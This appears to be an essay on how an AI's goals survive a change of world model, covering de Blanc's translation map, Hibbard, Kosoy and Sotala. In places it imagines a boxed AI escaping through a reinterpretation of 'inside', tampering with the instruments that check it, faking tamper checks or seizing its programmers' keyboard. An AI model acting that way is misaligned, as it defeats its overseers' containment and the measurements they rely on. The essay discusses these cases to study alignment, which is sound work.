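The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that successive theories can be *incommensurable*, meaning that the terms of one can't be fully translated into those of the other. He also argued that a change of theory can change what a word refers to. Pärnpuu uses the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's version of this idea. Newton's and Einstein's theories both explain the motion of the planets, but on Feyerabend's view there is no logical relation between their concepts, so no bridge law can connect them. Pärnpuu considers this the hardest type of ontology shift.

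If Feyerabend is right about mass, the loading AI cannot translate its limit and can only adopt a new one, which the theory does not determine. The concept of carbon seems less affected, since chemists kept most of their beliefs about it when they discovered nuclei. People learn the everyday word "box" without any physics, so the argument from incommensurability does not apply to it, except perhaps where "inside" depends on a theory of location.

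Other work makes the break between theories look less severe. *Reference Change of Natural Kind Terms* concludes that words for natural kinds can change their reference, but that defenders of Kuhn's claim have not conclusively shown that they do. Zenker and Gärdenfors (2014), in *Communication, Rationality, and Conceptual Changes in Scientific Theories*, call the step from Newton to relativity a "deep conceptual change", but describe it as a change within a space of dimensions. Masterton, Zenker and Gärdenfors (2017), in *Using conceptual spaces to exhibit conceptual continuity through scientific theory change*, trace both continuities and changes from classical mechanics to relativity and to quantum mechanics. They also give reasons to doubt the common view that relativity is closer to classical mechanics than quantum mechanics is. An agent could perhaps follow its concepts through such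 a change one dimension at a time, but if its goal were to limit mass, it would still have to decide which kind of mass to limit.

The *causal theory* of Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam makes reference much more stable. On Kripke's account, "Aristotle" refers to the man at the origin of the chain of uses that led to ours, even if much of what we believe about him is false. Putnam (1973) argues against the assumption that knowing what a word means is just being in a certain psychological state. For substances, the theory implies that "carbon" refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as the samples from which people learned the word, so they were talking about atoms with six protons before anyone had heard of protons. Similarly, when Joseph Priestley wrote of "dephlogisticated air", he was referring to the oxygen in his vessel, although his description of it was wrong.

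This would suit the diamond maximizer, but it doesn't settle what "the same nature" means. Carbon-14 atoms have the same number of protons as the atoms in the samples but a different number of neutrons, and the causal history doesn't determine which similarity counts. Under the theory, the trainers' box is clearly the object they pointed to, whatever physicists discover about its walls, but the theory doesn't determine how far the inside extends in a dimension that none of their examples explored. The theory also needs some further condition to explain why "phlogiston" referred to nothing, since real fires caused chemists to use the word.

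The causal theory may not apply to an AI at all. Cappelen and Dever argue in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that the reference of human words depends on contingent facts about people, such as that we let experts correct us and care who stands at the origin of a name. If we had behaved differently, our words would have worked differently, and an AI's internal categories may get their content in some other way. If the diamond maximizer just counts entries of a certain type in its model, without treating any sample or expert as an authority, then we can't use the causal theory's account of the English word "carbon" to predict what the agent will count.

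David Lewis (a different philosopher from the Peter Lewis of the counting anomaly) proposed that scientific terms get their reference from the roles that theories give them. The method in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) is to replace each new term in a theory with a variable. An early theory of carbon becomes, roughly, "there is a kind of atom *x* that forms four bonds, makes up diamond and graphite, and cannot be divided". The things that make all of this true together *realize* the theory. The outcome depends on how many realizations there are:

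- If there is exactly one, each term names the thing that fills its role.
- If there is none, the terms name nothing, as with phlogiston.
- If there are several, Lewis again holds that the terms name nothing, because any choice between them would be arbitrary.

Strictly, nothing realizes the early theory of carbon, since atoms can be divided. Lewis allows that a term might name whatever comes nearest to filling its role, as long as it comes near enough, but he doesn't say how near that is. Atoms with six protons surely qualify. Newton's theory of mass has two near-realizations, one with rest mass and one with relativistic mass, and unless one of them is clearly nearer, the loading AI can't use Lewis's rule to choose between them. The quantum readings of "inside the box" raise the same problem.

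Whether an old concept fits also depends on which statements help to define it. If carbon atoms must be indivisible, then carbon never existed. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, grants that nothing seems to decide which assumptions help to define a term, but argues that this doesn't normally leave its reference undetermined. This seems right for carbon, since almost any reasonable selection of assumptions picks out the same atoms. But normal usage may be a poor guide for an agent that searches among extreme options, because different selections pick out different things in cases like a spacecraft travelling at 0.6 of the speed of light.

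### Is rebinding a choice of values?

To carry its goal into the new model, an agent has to *rebind* the goal's terms, which means redefining them so that they refer to something in that model. The Arbital article argues that this is partly a choice of values. The old goal treated people, or carbon atoms, as wholes that either counted or did not. The new model describes them as arrangements of parts, and it also describes arrangements that have only some of those parts. Any new definition of "person" will include some of these partial arrangements and exclude others. A complete description of a chimpanzee's brain does not entail how much chimpanzees matter, so whoever writes the definition also decides a moral question.

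Knowing what a word refers to is not enough to know whether a thing meets the designers' needs. A defender of the causal theory might reply that reference decides whether the old concept still fits, since chemists count carbon-14 as carbon. But if the designers wanted diamonds that would last for a million years, diamonds made of carbon-14 are useless to them, because carbon-14 decays long before then.

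The article also considers limiting the problem by separating a formal part from the edge cases. If carbon-12 were the only isotope, redefining carbon would raise no hard moral question, but someone would still need a method for finding it in the new model. One could develop that method first, make sure the goal covers at least carbon-12, and have the agent identify the doubtful cases and ask its programmers about them. The court in *Causby* did something similar when it protected the air just above the farm and left the exact limit for later cases.

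This separation works well for carbon because natural diamonds supply many undisputed cases. In Flatland the undisputed cases are on the ground, and for mass they are slow-moving loads. Phlogiston has no undisputed cases, so a formal method has nothing to start from and the answer depends entirely on what the designers wanted.

Even when a concept has a core of clear cases, a maximizer may have reasons to move outside it. Suppose a diamond-making agent counts carbon atoms and makes them from a fixed number of protons and neutrons. It gets about 9% more atoms by making carbon-11, which has five neutrons, instead of carbon-12, which has six. Half of the carbon-11 decays within about 20 minutes, so hardly anyone would want such diamonds, but an agent that counts atoms at a single moment would prefer them. The designers could prevent this by telling the agent to give doubtful cases no weight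 until someone rules on them. But that is also a decision about values, and it would be harsh on chimpanzees if they were one of the doubtful cases.

### Whether to preserve a limited concept

So far the aim has been to keep as much of the old concept as possible. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer questions whether that aim suits AI that surpasses us as far as we surpass ants. Such an AI would have options that our concepts hardly fit. People can't give direct examples of options they can't conceive of, so Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants and do what the ants want in the ants' own terms.

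In one of Conitzer's stories, the humans may study the world freely but may take only actions that ants would recognize. They identify a deadly fungus and lead infected ants away from the colony, but they may not develop a drug against it, and many colonies collapse. In another, the Ant Hill is a "sacred concept" that nobody may modify. To protect the ants, the humans fill other planets with laboratories, guard against volcanoes and meteorites, and plan to move the Earth to safety as the sun changes, but the ants must stay where they are. Conitzer suggests that the ants might have liked to spread to other planets, even if this required slightly different hills.

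The alternative is to change the concept as the ants would wish if they understood the new options. In Conitzer's last story, a council of humans tries to work this out, and has some ants accelerated to nearly the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the question of what the ants would want has an answer, because ants that understood it would be very different creatures. This is a problem for anyone who judges a goal's survival by whether its designers would endorse the result. Unlike the trainers, who could learn enough quantum mechanics to judge what had happened to their box, Conitzer's ants could never learn enough to judge for themselves.

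Conitzer doesn't claim that his stories cover every approach, and he accepts that some people might be content with the protected ant hills. His argument also seems stronger for goals that give an AI something to achieve than for goals that restrain it. If the trainers insist on their old concept of the box, they may lose whatever good the AI could have done outside, but if they let the AI revise the concept, it may get out in a way they would never have allowed.

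## Rewriting a utility function for a new model

Leaving an agent's goal exactly as its designers wrote it, instead of rebinding it to the new model, can fail even if the agent has unlimited computing power and learns perfectly from evidence. The Arbital article on ontology identification shows how, using a version of the diamond maximizer.

### An agent that believes only in atoms

AIXI would be hard to turn into a diamond maximizer. Its hypotheses are arbitrary programs that predict its input. If it has a webcam, a programmer knows that a program's output stands for the next bits from the camera, but there is no general way to look inside the program and count the diamonds. The article therefore imagines a narrower agent, AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses are all simulated universes of indivisible atoms that follow the physics of about 1900. Each simulation represents a carbon atom as an object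 of type 6, with a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other atoms, all of type 6.

Otherwise the agent works much like AIXI. It favours simpler universes and those that best predict what its webcam shows, but it takes the action that maximises the expected amount of diamond up to some future date, rather than the expected reward.

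Suppose this agent sees the results of quantum experiments, which no simple universe of indivisible atoms produces. The agent's hypotheses cover every arrangement of atoms, including a gigantic computer that simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. That hypothesis is complicated, so it starts with a tiny probability, but enough evidence can make up for this. Say it starts out 2<sup>1000</sup> times less probable than the best simple universe. If it predicts every experimental result with certainty, while the simple universe gives each result a probability of one half, the two hypotheses are equally probable after 1,000 results. After 1,100, the computer is 2<sup>100</sup> times more probable.

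The agent now believes that the diamonds it sees are patterns in the computer's memory, and its utility function doesn't count such patterns. The agent cares only about diamond outside the simulation, in the universe where it thinks the computer is. The article says it is not obvious how such an agent would behave, but the agent would have no reason to turn the carbon around us into diamond.

One might blame this on the agent's narrow beliefs and let it consider universes made of quarks as well. That would not help if its utility function gave all of those universes the same utility. Let *q* be the probability that it lives in a quark universe, *c* the utility it assigns to every such universe, and *E*(*a*) the diamond it expects from action *a* if atoms are indivisible after all. The expected utility of *a* is

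(1 − *q*) *E*(*a*) + *qc*.

The second term is the same for every action, and the factor 1 − *q* shrinks all differences between actions by the same proportion. Suppose one action would yield 100 tonnes of diamond in an atomic universe and another would yield 40. With *q* = 0.999999 and *c* = 0, their expected utilities are 0.0001 and 0.00004, so the agent still chooses the first. An agent that is almost certain it lives in a quark universe therefore acts just like one that gives quark universes zero probability. The constant can arise without designers choosing it, because a function that counts type-6 objects returns zero for any universe that has none.

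The workshop AI that wanted to keep the air free of phlogiston would behave the same way if it still slightly suspected that phlogiston exists. It would keep acting on that remote possibility.

In October 2011, Stuart Armstrong posted a typology of ontological crises on LessWrong. A commenter objected that an agent never has such a crisis if its designers specify its prior and utility function in one ontology, because it can never abandon that ontology. It will either become more and more confused or, if its hypotheses are rich enough, model its observations in the old terms. Its utility function continues to apply unchanged. The commenter contrasted this with de Blanc's agent, which explicitly moves from one ontology to another.

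The objection is correct about AIXI-atomic, which constructs such a model when it infers the giant computer. But the commenter granted that the designers still have a problem, since their utility function may no longer correspond to reality in the way they intended. The commenter also thought it unlikely that anyone would build an agent with a prior and a utility function in the same hand-written ontology. An agent that replaces its representations as it learns is more realistic, and it needs a rule for carrying its goal from one representation to the next.

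### De Blanc's translation

The Arbital article says that nobody has a candidate formula for this rule. De Blanc had already made a first attempt for small models. His method applies to *finite-state models*, which have a finite number of states that the agent can't observe directly. At each step, the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation that depends only on that state. Both the new state and the observation may depend partly on chance.

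A model with *n* states can be written as a set of matrices. For each action *x*, there is an *n* × *n* transition matrix *T<sup>x</sup>*, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that the action takes the agent from state *j* to state *i*. The output matrix *A* gives the probability of each observation in each state. Every column adds up to 1. The old model has matrices *T*<sub>0</sub><sup>*x*</sup> and *A*<sub>0</sub>, and the new one has *T*<sub>1</sub><sup>*x*</sup> and *A*<sub>1</sub>. The two models must have the same actions and possible observations.

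De Blanc's *translation map*, *φ*, turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The new utility function is *U* ∘ *φ*, so the agent applies *φ* and then the old utility function *U*. If *φ* assigns a new state probability 0.3 on an old state worth 1 and probability 0.7 on an old state worth 0, the new state is worth 0.3.

To find *φ*, de Blanc also looks for a map *φ*<sup>−1</sup> from the old model to the new one, which need not be an exact inverse. The two maps should let the agent use either model in place of the other. The agent can predict the result of action *x* in the new model by translating the state into the old model with *φ*, applying *T*<sub>0</sub><sup>*x*</sup>, and translating the result back with *φ*<sup>−1</sup>. The product *φ*<sup>−1</sup>*T*<sub>0</sub><sup>*x*</sup>*φ* should therefore be close to *T*<sub>1</sub><sup>*x*</sup>.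 The two models should also predict similar observations, so *A*<sub>0</sub>*φ* should be close to *A*<sub>1</sub>.

De Blanc measures closeness by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. For a true distribution *p* and an approximation *r*, this is

*D*(*p* ‖ *r*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>* ln(*p<sub>i</sub>* / *r<sub>i</sub>*).

It is 0 if the two agree and grows as *r* gives less probability to what really happens. If one outcome is certain and the approximation gives it a probability of one half, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the approximation gives it no probability at all, the divergence is infinite. For a pair of matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns. He then looks for the maps that minimize

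Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *D*(*T*<sub>1</sub><sup>*x*</sup> ‖ *φ*<sup>−1</sup>*T*<sub>0</sub><sup>*x*</sup>*φ*) + *D*(*A*<sub>1</sub> ‖ *A*<sub>0</sub>*φ*) + Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *D*(*T*<sub>0</sub><sup>*x*</sup> ‖ *φT*<sub>1</sub><sup>*x*</sup>*φ*<sup>−1</sup>) + *D*(*A*<sub>0</sub> ‖ *A*<sub>1</sub>*φ*<sup>−1</sup>).

The observation terms in de Blanc's printed formula multiply matrices of incompatible sizes, so the terms here instead follow his description in words.

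### A corridor with one square too many

De Blanc tried this on the agent in the corridor, which believes there are four squares and then learns there are five. It can step left or right, and stays put if it tries to go past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. A simple program started from random maps and made small improvements until it found no more. Its ten runs stopped at several different points. The best *φ* they found was as follows. Each column shows how a new square divides among the old ones.

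| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*φ*<sup>−1</sup> maps the old squares to the new ones, and it maps each end square to the corresponding end square. It maps old square 2 to new square 2 with probability 0.715, new square 3 with probability 0.270 and new square 1 with probability 0.014. It maps old square 3 to new square 4 with probability 0.715, new square 3 with probability 0.283 and new square 1 with probability 0.001.

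These maps are far from perfect. Suppose the agent steps left from new square 4 to new square 3. In the old model, this becomes a move from old square 3 to old square 2. *φ*<sup>−1</sup> then maps old square 2 to new square 3 with a probability of only 0.270. This prediction adds −ln 0.270, or 1.31, to the quantity that de Blanc minimizes. The total is about 6.9, almost all of it from predictions about movement.

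The goal of standing at the right end still carries over exactly. The utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1 in the old model and are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 in the new one. It helps that the agent can see the right end, since only one square in each model produces that observation.

Other goals carry over less well. "Stand on the second square" becomes a utility of 1 on the new second square and 0.503 on the third. "Stand on the third square" becomes a utility of 1 on the fourth square and only 0.496 on the third. This would surprise someone who had counted from the left, but the old third square was also next to the right end, and *φ* preserves that relation instead. De Blanc's criterion does not take into account why someone chose the third square.

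De Blanc also applied the two maps in succession to see how much information they preserve. Going from the old model to the new one and back, the two end squares return to themselves with certainty and the two middle squares do so with a probability of about 0.85 each. One entry in the printed matrix for this round trip is 0.137, which must be a mistake, because its column would then add up to about 1.14 instead of 1. Multiplying the matrices gives 0.001. Going from the new model to the old one and back, squares 2 and 4 return with probability 0.715, but the middle square returns with a probability of only 0.276 and is more likely to end up as either of its neighbours. De Blanc describes both products as close to the identity matrix, which returns every state to itself. This description fits the second product less well, because a model with four states cannot fully distinguish five.

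### Harder cases for the translation

An agent might live in two identical rooms, north and south, and be able to either stay where it is or move to the other room. If the new model also has two identical rooms, the map that matches north with north and the map that swaps the rooms both get a perfect score of 0. De Blanc requires *φ* to depend only on the structure of the models and not on their labels, so the method gives no reason to choose one map over the other. The swap is harmless if the agent uses the matching *φ*<sup>−1</sup> to translate its belief about where it is, because its belief and its goal are then swapped together.

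Nearly identical rooms are more dangerous. Suppose a sensor detects light with probability 0.51 in the north room and 0.49 in the south room. Swapping the rooms adds only about 0.003 to the score, so even a small mismatch elsewhere in the models could give the swapped map the better score. An agent that then used its light sensor to work out its position from scratch would go to the wrong room.

The choice of closeness measure can also change the agent's goal. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives a different result if its two arguments are swapped. De Blanc specifies the order, with the models' own matrices as the true distributions and the translated ones as the approximations. But one could instead score each prediction in the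 corridor by the probability it gives to wrong results. De Blanc's map would then score about 4.6. A map that treats the middle square as the old second square, and sends old squares 2 and 3 to new squares 2 and 4, would get a better score of 4.0. Under the Kullback-Leibler divergence, this second map scores infinity because it rules out some movements that happen. With the second map, an agent told to stand on the second square would value the middle one equally.

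The reader's question therefore matters in practice. Another reader thought it was premature to look for an algorithm because choosing and upgrading an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems.

De Blanc acknowledges that the method is also impractical for large models. A model of only 30 yes-or-no properties has about a billion states, so a map between two such models has about 10<sup>18</sup> entries. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, new sensors, or models that divide time into different steps.

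Colthurst (2013) raised a different worry about larger models. Suppose an agent thinks there are ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and wants to be as far along as possible, so that *U*(*x*) = *x*. It then discovers that there are a hundred, numbered 0 to 99. If *φ* divides by ten and rounds down, the new utility function rises in steps. It gives positions 90 to 99 the same utility, so the agent has no reason to go past 90. Colthurst thinks the agent really wants something smooth, like *x*/10.

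A commenter replied that *φ* gives probabilities and can change gradually from one position to the next, so the steps need not occur. De Blanc's own map partly supports this. If an agent assigns the corridor's four squares utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the five new squares get 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. The middle square's utility lies between those of its neighbours, though the intervals are uneven.

Colthurst proposes giving the agent *meta-preferences*, a prior over utility functions. The agent would choose the most probable utility function for which each old state's utility equals the average utility of the new states that correspond to it. The prior might favour functions that are smooth, symmetric or simple. But Colthurst warns that mathematics can't settle every question about the new function. If designers make a robot averse to risks with one resource, and it later discovers another, the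 old utility function does not determine whether it should be as cautious with the new one. The designers still have to choose that preference themselves, though Colthurst's method makes the choice explicit.

A post by srconstantin suggests that an agent treat a change of ontology like any other action. It would predict what it would do after the change, and make the change only if its current values favored the expected results. This might protect it from an obviously bad map. However, it would have to predict with the model it has just found to be inaccurate, and that model can't describe the new states for which it most needs guidance.

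Colthurst also thought that an agent should not usually have to construct *φ*, since the evidence for a new theory tends to suggest how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for example, came with rules for combining velocities. This is a fair point about velocity, but the same theory left two candidates for the older concept of "mass", rest mass and relativistic mass.

Whatever map the agent uses, *U* ∘ *φ* is an average of old utilities, so no new state can score higher than the best old one or lower than the worst. If humans served Conitzer's ants by this method, a planet full of thriving colonies could never score higher than the best state in the ants' own model. For the boxed AI, the upper limit does little harm, because its designers only wanted it to stay where it was. The lower limit could matter more if the new physics allowed a disaster worse than any the designers had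 imagined.

We can also apply this kind of translation to the box example in quantum mechanics. De Blanc's method doesn't cover continuous models, but the Born rule provides a natural *φ*, which maps each wavefunction to a probability distribution over classical positions. The translated utility is then *P*(*B*), so "stay in the box" becomes "make *P*(*B*) as large as possible", which is only one of its possible readings.

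### When an exact translation exists

Research on *causal abstraction* uses a stricter test. It asks when a coarse causal model is a faithful summary of a detailed one. Roughly, acting in the detailed model and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then acting in the coarse model. In de Blanc's notation, this means

*φT*<sub>1</sub><sup>*x*</sup> = *T*<sub>0</sub><sup>*x*</sup>*φ* for every action *x*,

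with *A*<sub>0</sub>*φ* = *A*<sub>1</sub> so that the observations agree too.

Suppose the agent discovers that each of its four squares has a left half and a right half, and that every step takes it to the same half of the next square. If *φ* maps each half to its square, the test succeeds. Any goal about squares then translates exactly, with both halves of a square getting the same utility. The old goal gives no reason to distinguish between the halves, though someone may still want to.

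No map from the five-square corridor can pass. Suppose the agent starts at the right end and takes three steps left. In the old model it is then at the left end, but in the new one it is still one square away, and its sensors give different readings in those two positions.

An agent can translate its goal exactly when its new model adds detail to the old one without contradicting it. It may also be able to do so when the new model is simpler, provided that model keeps whatever the goal depends on. New physics more often resembles the five-square corridor, because scientists tend to adopt a new theory when the old one makes wrong predictions. An exact translation may then exist only for the circumstances in which the old theory was accurate, and elsewhere the agent needs an approximation like de Blanc's.

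### Describing the goal and searching for it again

Designers could avoid translating from an old model by describing what they care about and having the agent look for it in whatever model it learns. This is how Hibbard's model-based utility functions work. Given its history *h* of actions and observations, the agent first chooses the model *m* that explains the history best, which is the one that maximizes *P*(*h* | *m*) times the model's prior probability. It then averages utility over *z*, the possible histories of the model's hidden states:

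*u*(*h*) = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> *P*(*z* | *h*, *m*) *u<sub>m</sub>*(*h*, *z*).

If all that matters is whether the AI is in the box, and the model gives a probability of 0.9 that it is, then the utility is 0.9. Hibbard compares this with how he thinks about his dogs. He cannot see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges from this belief that they are happy.

How much designers can write in advance depends on what they know about the environment. For chess, they can program the whole model and define the utility function directly. Hibbard considers a model-based utility function impossible if they know nothing about the environment. The physical world lies between these cases, and designers can supply specifications for the agent to match to structures in its model. These could be texts, images, sounds or mathematical descriptions. A specification for a particular person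 might include a name, an address and some photographs. Hibbard had already proposed in 2008 that superintelligent machines should constantly relearn to recognize humans and their emotions, which amounts to repeating the matching as the model changes.

Repeating the search works only if a program can search the new model. The Arbital article suggests limiting an agent's hypotheses to a language with meaningful parts, as long as the language can still express an explanation for any computable pattern of input. Programmers who understood such a language could search for things that bond to four similar things in a tetrahedron, and rerun the search after each revision, without knowing beforehand which entry in the model meant "carbon".

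A successful search doesn't settle which reading of the goal is right. Photographs of the AI in its box, for example, match a state in which *P*(*B*) exceeds 0.99 just as well as one in which *P*(*B*) is as large as possible. Hibbard's later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) also points out that a learned model is only an approximation, because the agent's experience and computing power are limited. A utility function that the agent computes from the model therefore only approximates what the designers intended.

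Hibbard's approach may not fully protect against self-delusion, which it was originally meant to prevent. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues that some utility functions over states may directly favour self-delusion. An agent with the right model can still have a goal that favours deceiving its own sensors.

### Goals that an experiment could test

In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy (2019) instead defines rewards so that they apply in every ontology from the beginning. The agent does not perceive these rewards as it acts, but it could estimate them with an experiment that might be costly. Kosoy gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates money to prevent malaria in Africa. She may never see the result, but she could in principle find out.

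Attaching such rewards to the hidden states of a model can make the problem impossible to learn. Two hypotheses might predict exactly the same observations but differ on which action leads to the rewarded state, so the agent could never learn from experience which action to take. Kosoy compares this to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence and condition make no difference to anything in the world. De Blanc's method has a similar limitation. It matches states by how they respond to actions and what the agent observes in them, so it cannot tell apart states that are alike in both respects, even if the goal distinguishes between them.

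Kosoy therefore attaches rewards to *instrumental states*, which specify how probable each observation would be after any sequence of actions. If states in two models lead to the same predictions, they are the same instrumental state and have the same reward, however differently the models describe them. Kosoy also requires the reward to be continuous, and the reward of a probabilistic mixture of states to be the average of their rewards. Kosoy then proves that every such reward corresponds to an experiment that is certain to end, with a score whose expected value is the reward of the starting state.

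An experiment can destroy what it measures. Kosoy imagines an agent that makes paperclips inside a closed machine, using levers on the outside. Opening a shutter reveals the paperclips but also makes the machinery move chaotically, which ruins them. The agent does best by opening the shutter occasionally while it learns and otherwise keeping it shut. While the shutter is closed, the agent makes paperclips it can't see. An agent that cared only about seeing paperclips would have no reason to do this.

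The trainers of the boxed AI could choose an experiment that looks for every part of the AI and gives a score of 1 if they are all inside the box. In classical physics, the reward would be 1 or 0, as before. In quantum mechanics, it would be *P*(*B*), the same goal that translation by the Born rule produces. The reward depends on the state before the experiment, so the AI would gain nothing merely by avoiding checks, whereas it could if its goal were to pass every measurement.

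A goal of this kind survives new physics because it is about what the agent would observe, but this also makes it vulnerable to deception. If the AI could tamper with the instruments so that the experiment always found it inside, it would get the full reward wherever it was. The trainers could have the experiment check for tampering, but the AI might be able to fake that result too. The trainers must also decide what to test before they know what the new theory will contain. For example, a chemist who had never heard of isotopes would not have tested a diamond for the radioactivity of carbon-14.

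Kosoy discusses a further problem, which arises when an agent may have to sacrifice itself. A robot bodyguard might need to block a bullet with its body. If the robot makes no informative observations after it is destroyed, its instrumental state is the same whether the person lives or dies, so its reward is also the same. Kosoy suggests possible fixes, including an outside advisor, but they require additional assumptions.

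Kosoy describes this approach as a way to avoid de Blanc's problem, but designers still have to turn a goal stated in one ontology, such as "stay in the box", into a reward over instrumental states.

### Asking the programmers

Since every method leaves some choices open, the agent could ask its programmers about them. Kosoy's framework allows this, because an experiment can be a question to a human. Questions take people's time, so the agent has to decide which ones are worth asking.

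De Blanc's map could help the agent decide when to ask. The column for the middle square divides almost equally between two old squares, which signals that the correspondence is doubtful. An agent whose goal is to stand at the right end can ignore this, because both old squares had a utility of 0. An agent whose goal is to stand on the second square should ask whether the middle one counts. But the signal isn't reliable. If the goal is to stand on the third square, *φ* shifts the target to the fourth square without dividing the column, so an agent that asked only about divided columns would never mention the shift.

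The programmers must also understand the question. People could tell an agent whether to count the middle of a corridor. But to decide how large *P*(*B*) should be for the AI to count as inside the box, they would first need to learn some quantum mechanics and work out what the agent would do under each answer.

The agent must also know whom to ask. The Arbital article points out that the agent's definition of a programmer is part of its goal system and may fail in the same way as its definition of a diamond. If the definition requires programmers to be made of carbon atoms, an agent that finds only quantum fields may be unable to locate any. AIXI-atomic would regard the people in front of its webcam as patterns in the giant computer's memory, so a rule telling it to consult programmers made of indivisible atoms would send it looking for them outside the simulation.

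The designers could define programmers by what they do. If they counted whoever types at a certain keyboard, the agent would accept answers from anyone who took over the keyboard, and might take it over itself. They could instead count whoever caused the agent's code to exist. This definition should survive most changes in the agent's model of physics, since an agent that plans needs some model of causes and effects. But the causes of the code also include the programmers' teachers and the company that paid them, so the agent would need a rule for which causes count as programmers. If it were unsure how to apply that rule in its new model, it could not ask the programmers without first deciding who they were.

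## The argument that the goal stays with the old model

An agent needs to translate its goal only if it gives up the model in which the goal makes sense. Sotala suggests that the boxed AI might not give it up. His argument, which he spread over two posts, runs as follows:

1. An agent forms concepts because they help it obtain reward.
2. The AI earned its reward for staying in the box while it reasoned about its location in classical terms.
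3. An agent chooses among world models by how useful they are and how much they cost to run, not by accuracy alone.
4. The AI's classical model predicts that reasoning about location in purely quantum terms would end with the AI outside the box, which it has learned to avoid.
5. The AI therefore keeps the classical model for reasoning about its location, and "inside the box" goes on meaning what it always meant.

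Sotala compares the AI with a physicist who learns quantum mechanics. The physicist could conclude that location is ill-defined and that jumping from a sixth-floor window is therefore safe. Sotala would bet that most physicists don't draw this conclusion. They use quantum concepts to make discoveries, gain status and pay the rent, but the classical model is more useful for staying healthy and seeing friends. Redefining location changes only how the physicist describes the fall. Likewise, a person would still get hungry after deciding that food has no location.

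Sotala acknowledges that these ideas are preliminary. He had no rigorous account of how to make an AI reason like the physicist. His 2016 paper, *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, used the same view of concepts to define human values, but he conceded that the theory was not yet specific enough to make new predictions.

### World models as tools

Sotala treats a world model as a tool that an agent picks up when it is worth using. Normally, the value of a state *s* depends on the agent's *policy* π, its rule for choosing actions. Sotala also makes it depend on the world model *m*. If *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reward after *t* steps and *γ* is the discount for each step of delay, then

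*V*<sup>π</sup>(*s*, *m*) = E[*r*<sub>0</sub> + *γr*<sub>1</sub> + *γ*²*r*<sub>2</sub> + ... | *s*, π, *m*].

The model matters because it determines what the agent expects to happen, takes time and computing power to run, and affects what the agent will do later. For example, someone who adopts a flattering view of their own abilities may gain confidence but then make worse decisions.

In Sotala's example, an AI tries to please someone by predicting their reactions. It has a coarse psychological model that takes 1 second and is right 80% of the time, and a detailed one that takes 5 seconds and is right 95% of the time. Suppose a right answer is worth +1, a wrong one −1, and each second of waiting costs *c*. The expected results are

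- coarse model: 0.80 − 0.20 − *c* = 0.6 − *c*
- detailed model: 0.95 − 0.05 − 5*c* = 0.9 − 5*c*

The detailed model is better only if 4*c* is less than 0.3, so *c*, the penalty for each second of waiting, must be less than 0.075. If *c* is 0.1, the AI does better with the model it knows is less accurate.

The choice also depends on how bad a mistake is. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 instead of 1, the detailed model is worth using as long as the penalty per second is less than 0.375. Trainers who put an AI in a box presumably consider an escape a very bad mistake, which favors using quantum physics where it disagrees with classical physics about whether the AI is inside. But the two almost never disagree about something as large as a computer, and a quantum calculation for all of its particles would be far too slow, so the classical model is clearly better for everyday movements.

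AIXI would not make this trade-off, because it looks for the simplest program that reproduces its observations and ignores how much computation it takes to run. Sotala thinks many people who discuss ontology shifts have a similar agent in mind, and so assume that an AI must replace classical physics once it learns that quantum physics is more accurate. He argues that no sensible design for a real AI would work like that.

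### Testing the premises

Sotala's evidence that reward shapes concepts comes from an agent that the AI company DeepMind described in 2015, which learned to play 49 Atari games. Sotala reports that in Space Invaders, the agent had similar internal representations for situations that looked different but had similar values, and dissimilar ones for situations that looked alike but differed in value. This fits the premise, but the agent learned from its game scores, so we would expect value to shape its concepts.

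People also form concepts without reward. A commenter pointed out that the brain forms many of them by linking things that occur together. Sotala had made a similar concession, noting that children learn to distinguish a container's volume from its height as they mature. He added that curiosity is itself rewarding and that people are curious about some subjects and not others, so reward still influences which concepts they develop. The box example depends on why the AI has its concept of location. If the AI formed that concept to predict what its camera would show, it could replace the concept with one that predicts better, even if the old one had also helped it earn reward.

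The trainers rewarded the AI for being in the box, whatever physics it used to stay there. It used classical physics, but an AI that used quantum mechanics would have chosen practically the same movements for a large object and earned the same reward. One of Sotala's readers argued that a new theory has to explain why the old one worked, and that if both theories lead to the same actions, there is little reason to insist on the old one.

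Another reader doubted that the trainers' instruction had much to do with classical physics. The trainers might point to a marked area and explain that they need to know what the AI can affect. The AI could then test any new interpretation of "inside" by asking whether the trainers would still know where the AI was. This test seems more robust than a geometrical definition, but the reader thought it would be hard to be sure that the trainers had included every safeguard of this kind.

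A commenter observed that an AI with a quantum computer might run classical and quantum models about equally efficiently. It would then use the more general quantum model for its predictions, even if its goal was still in classical terms. It would need a map from quantum states to classical positions, which again raises the choice between requiring certainty, allowing a tolerance, maximizing the probability of being inside the box and passing every measurement. The AI might find a way to act outside the box under one of these definitions while still counting as inside under another. Keeping the goal in the old model therefore avoids a translation only if the AI also makes its predictions with that model.

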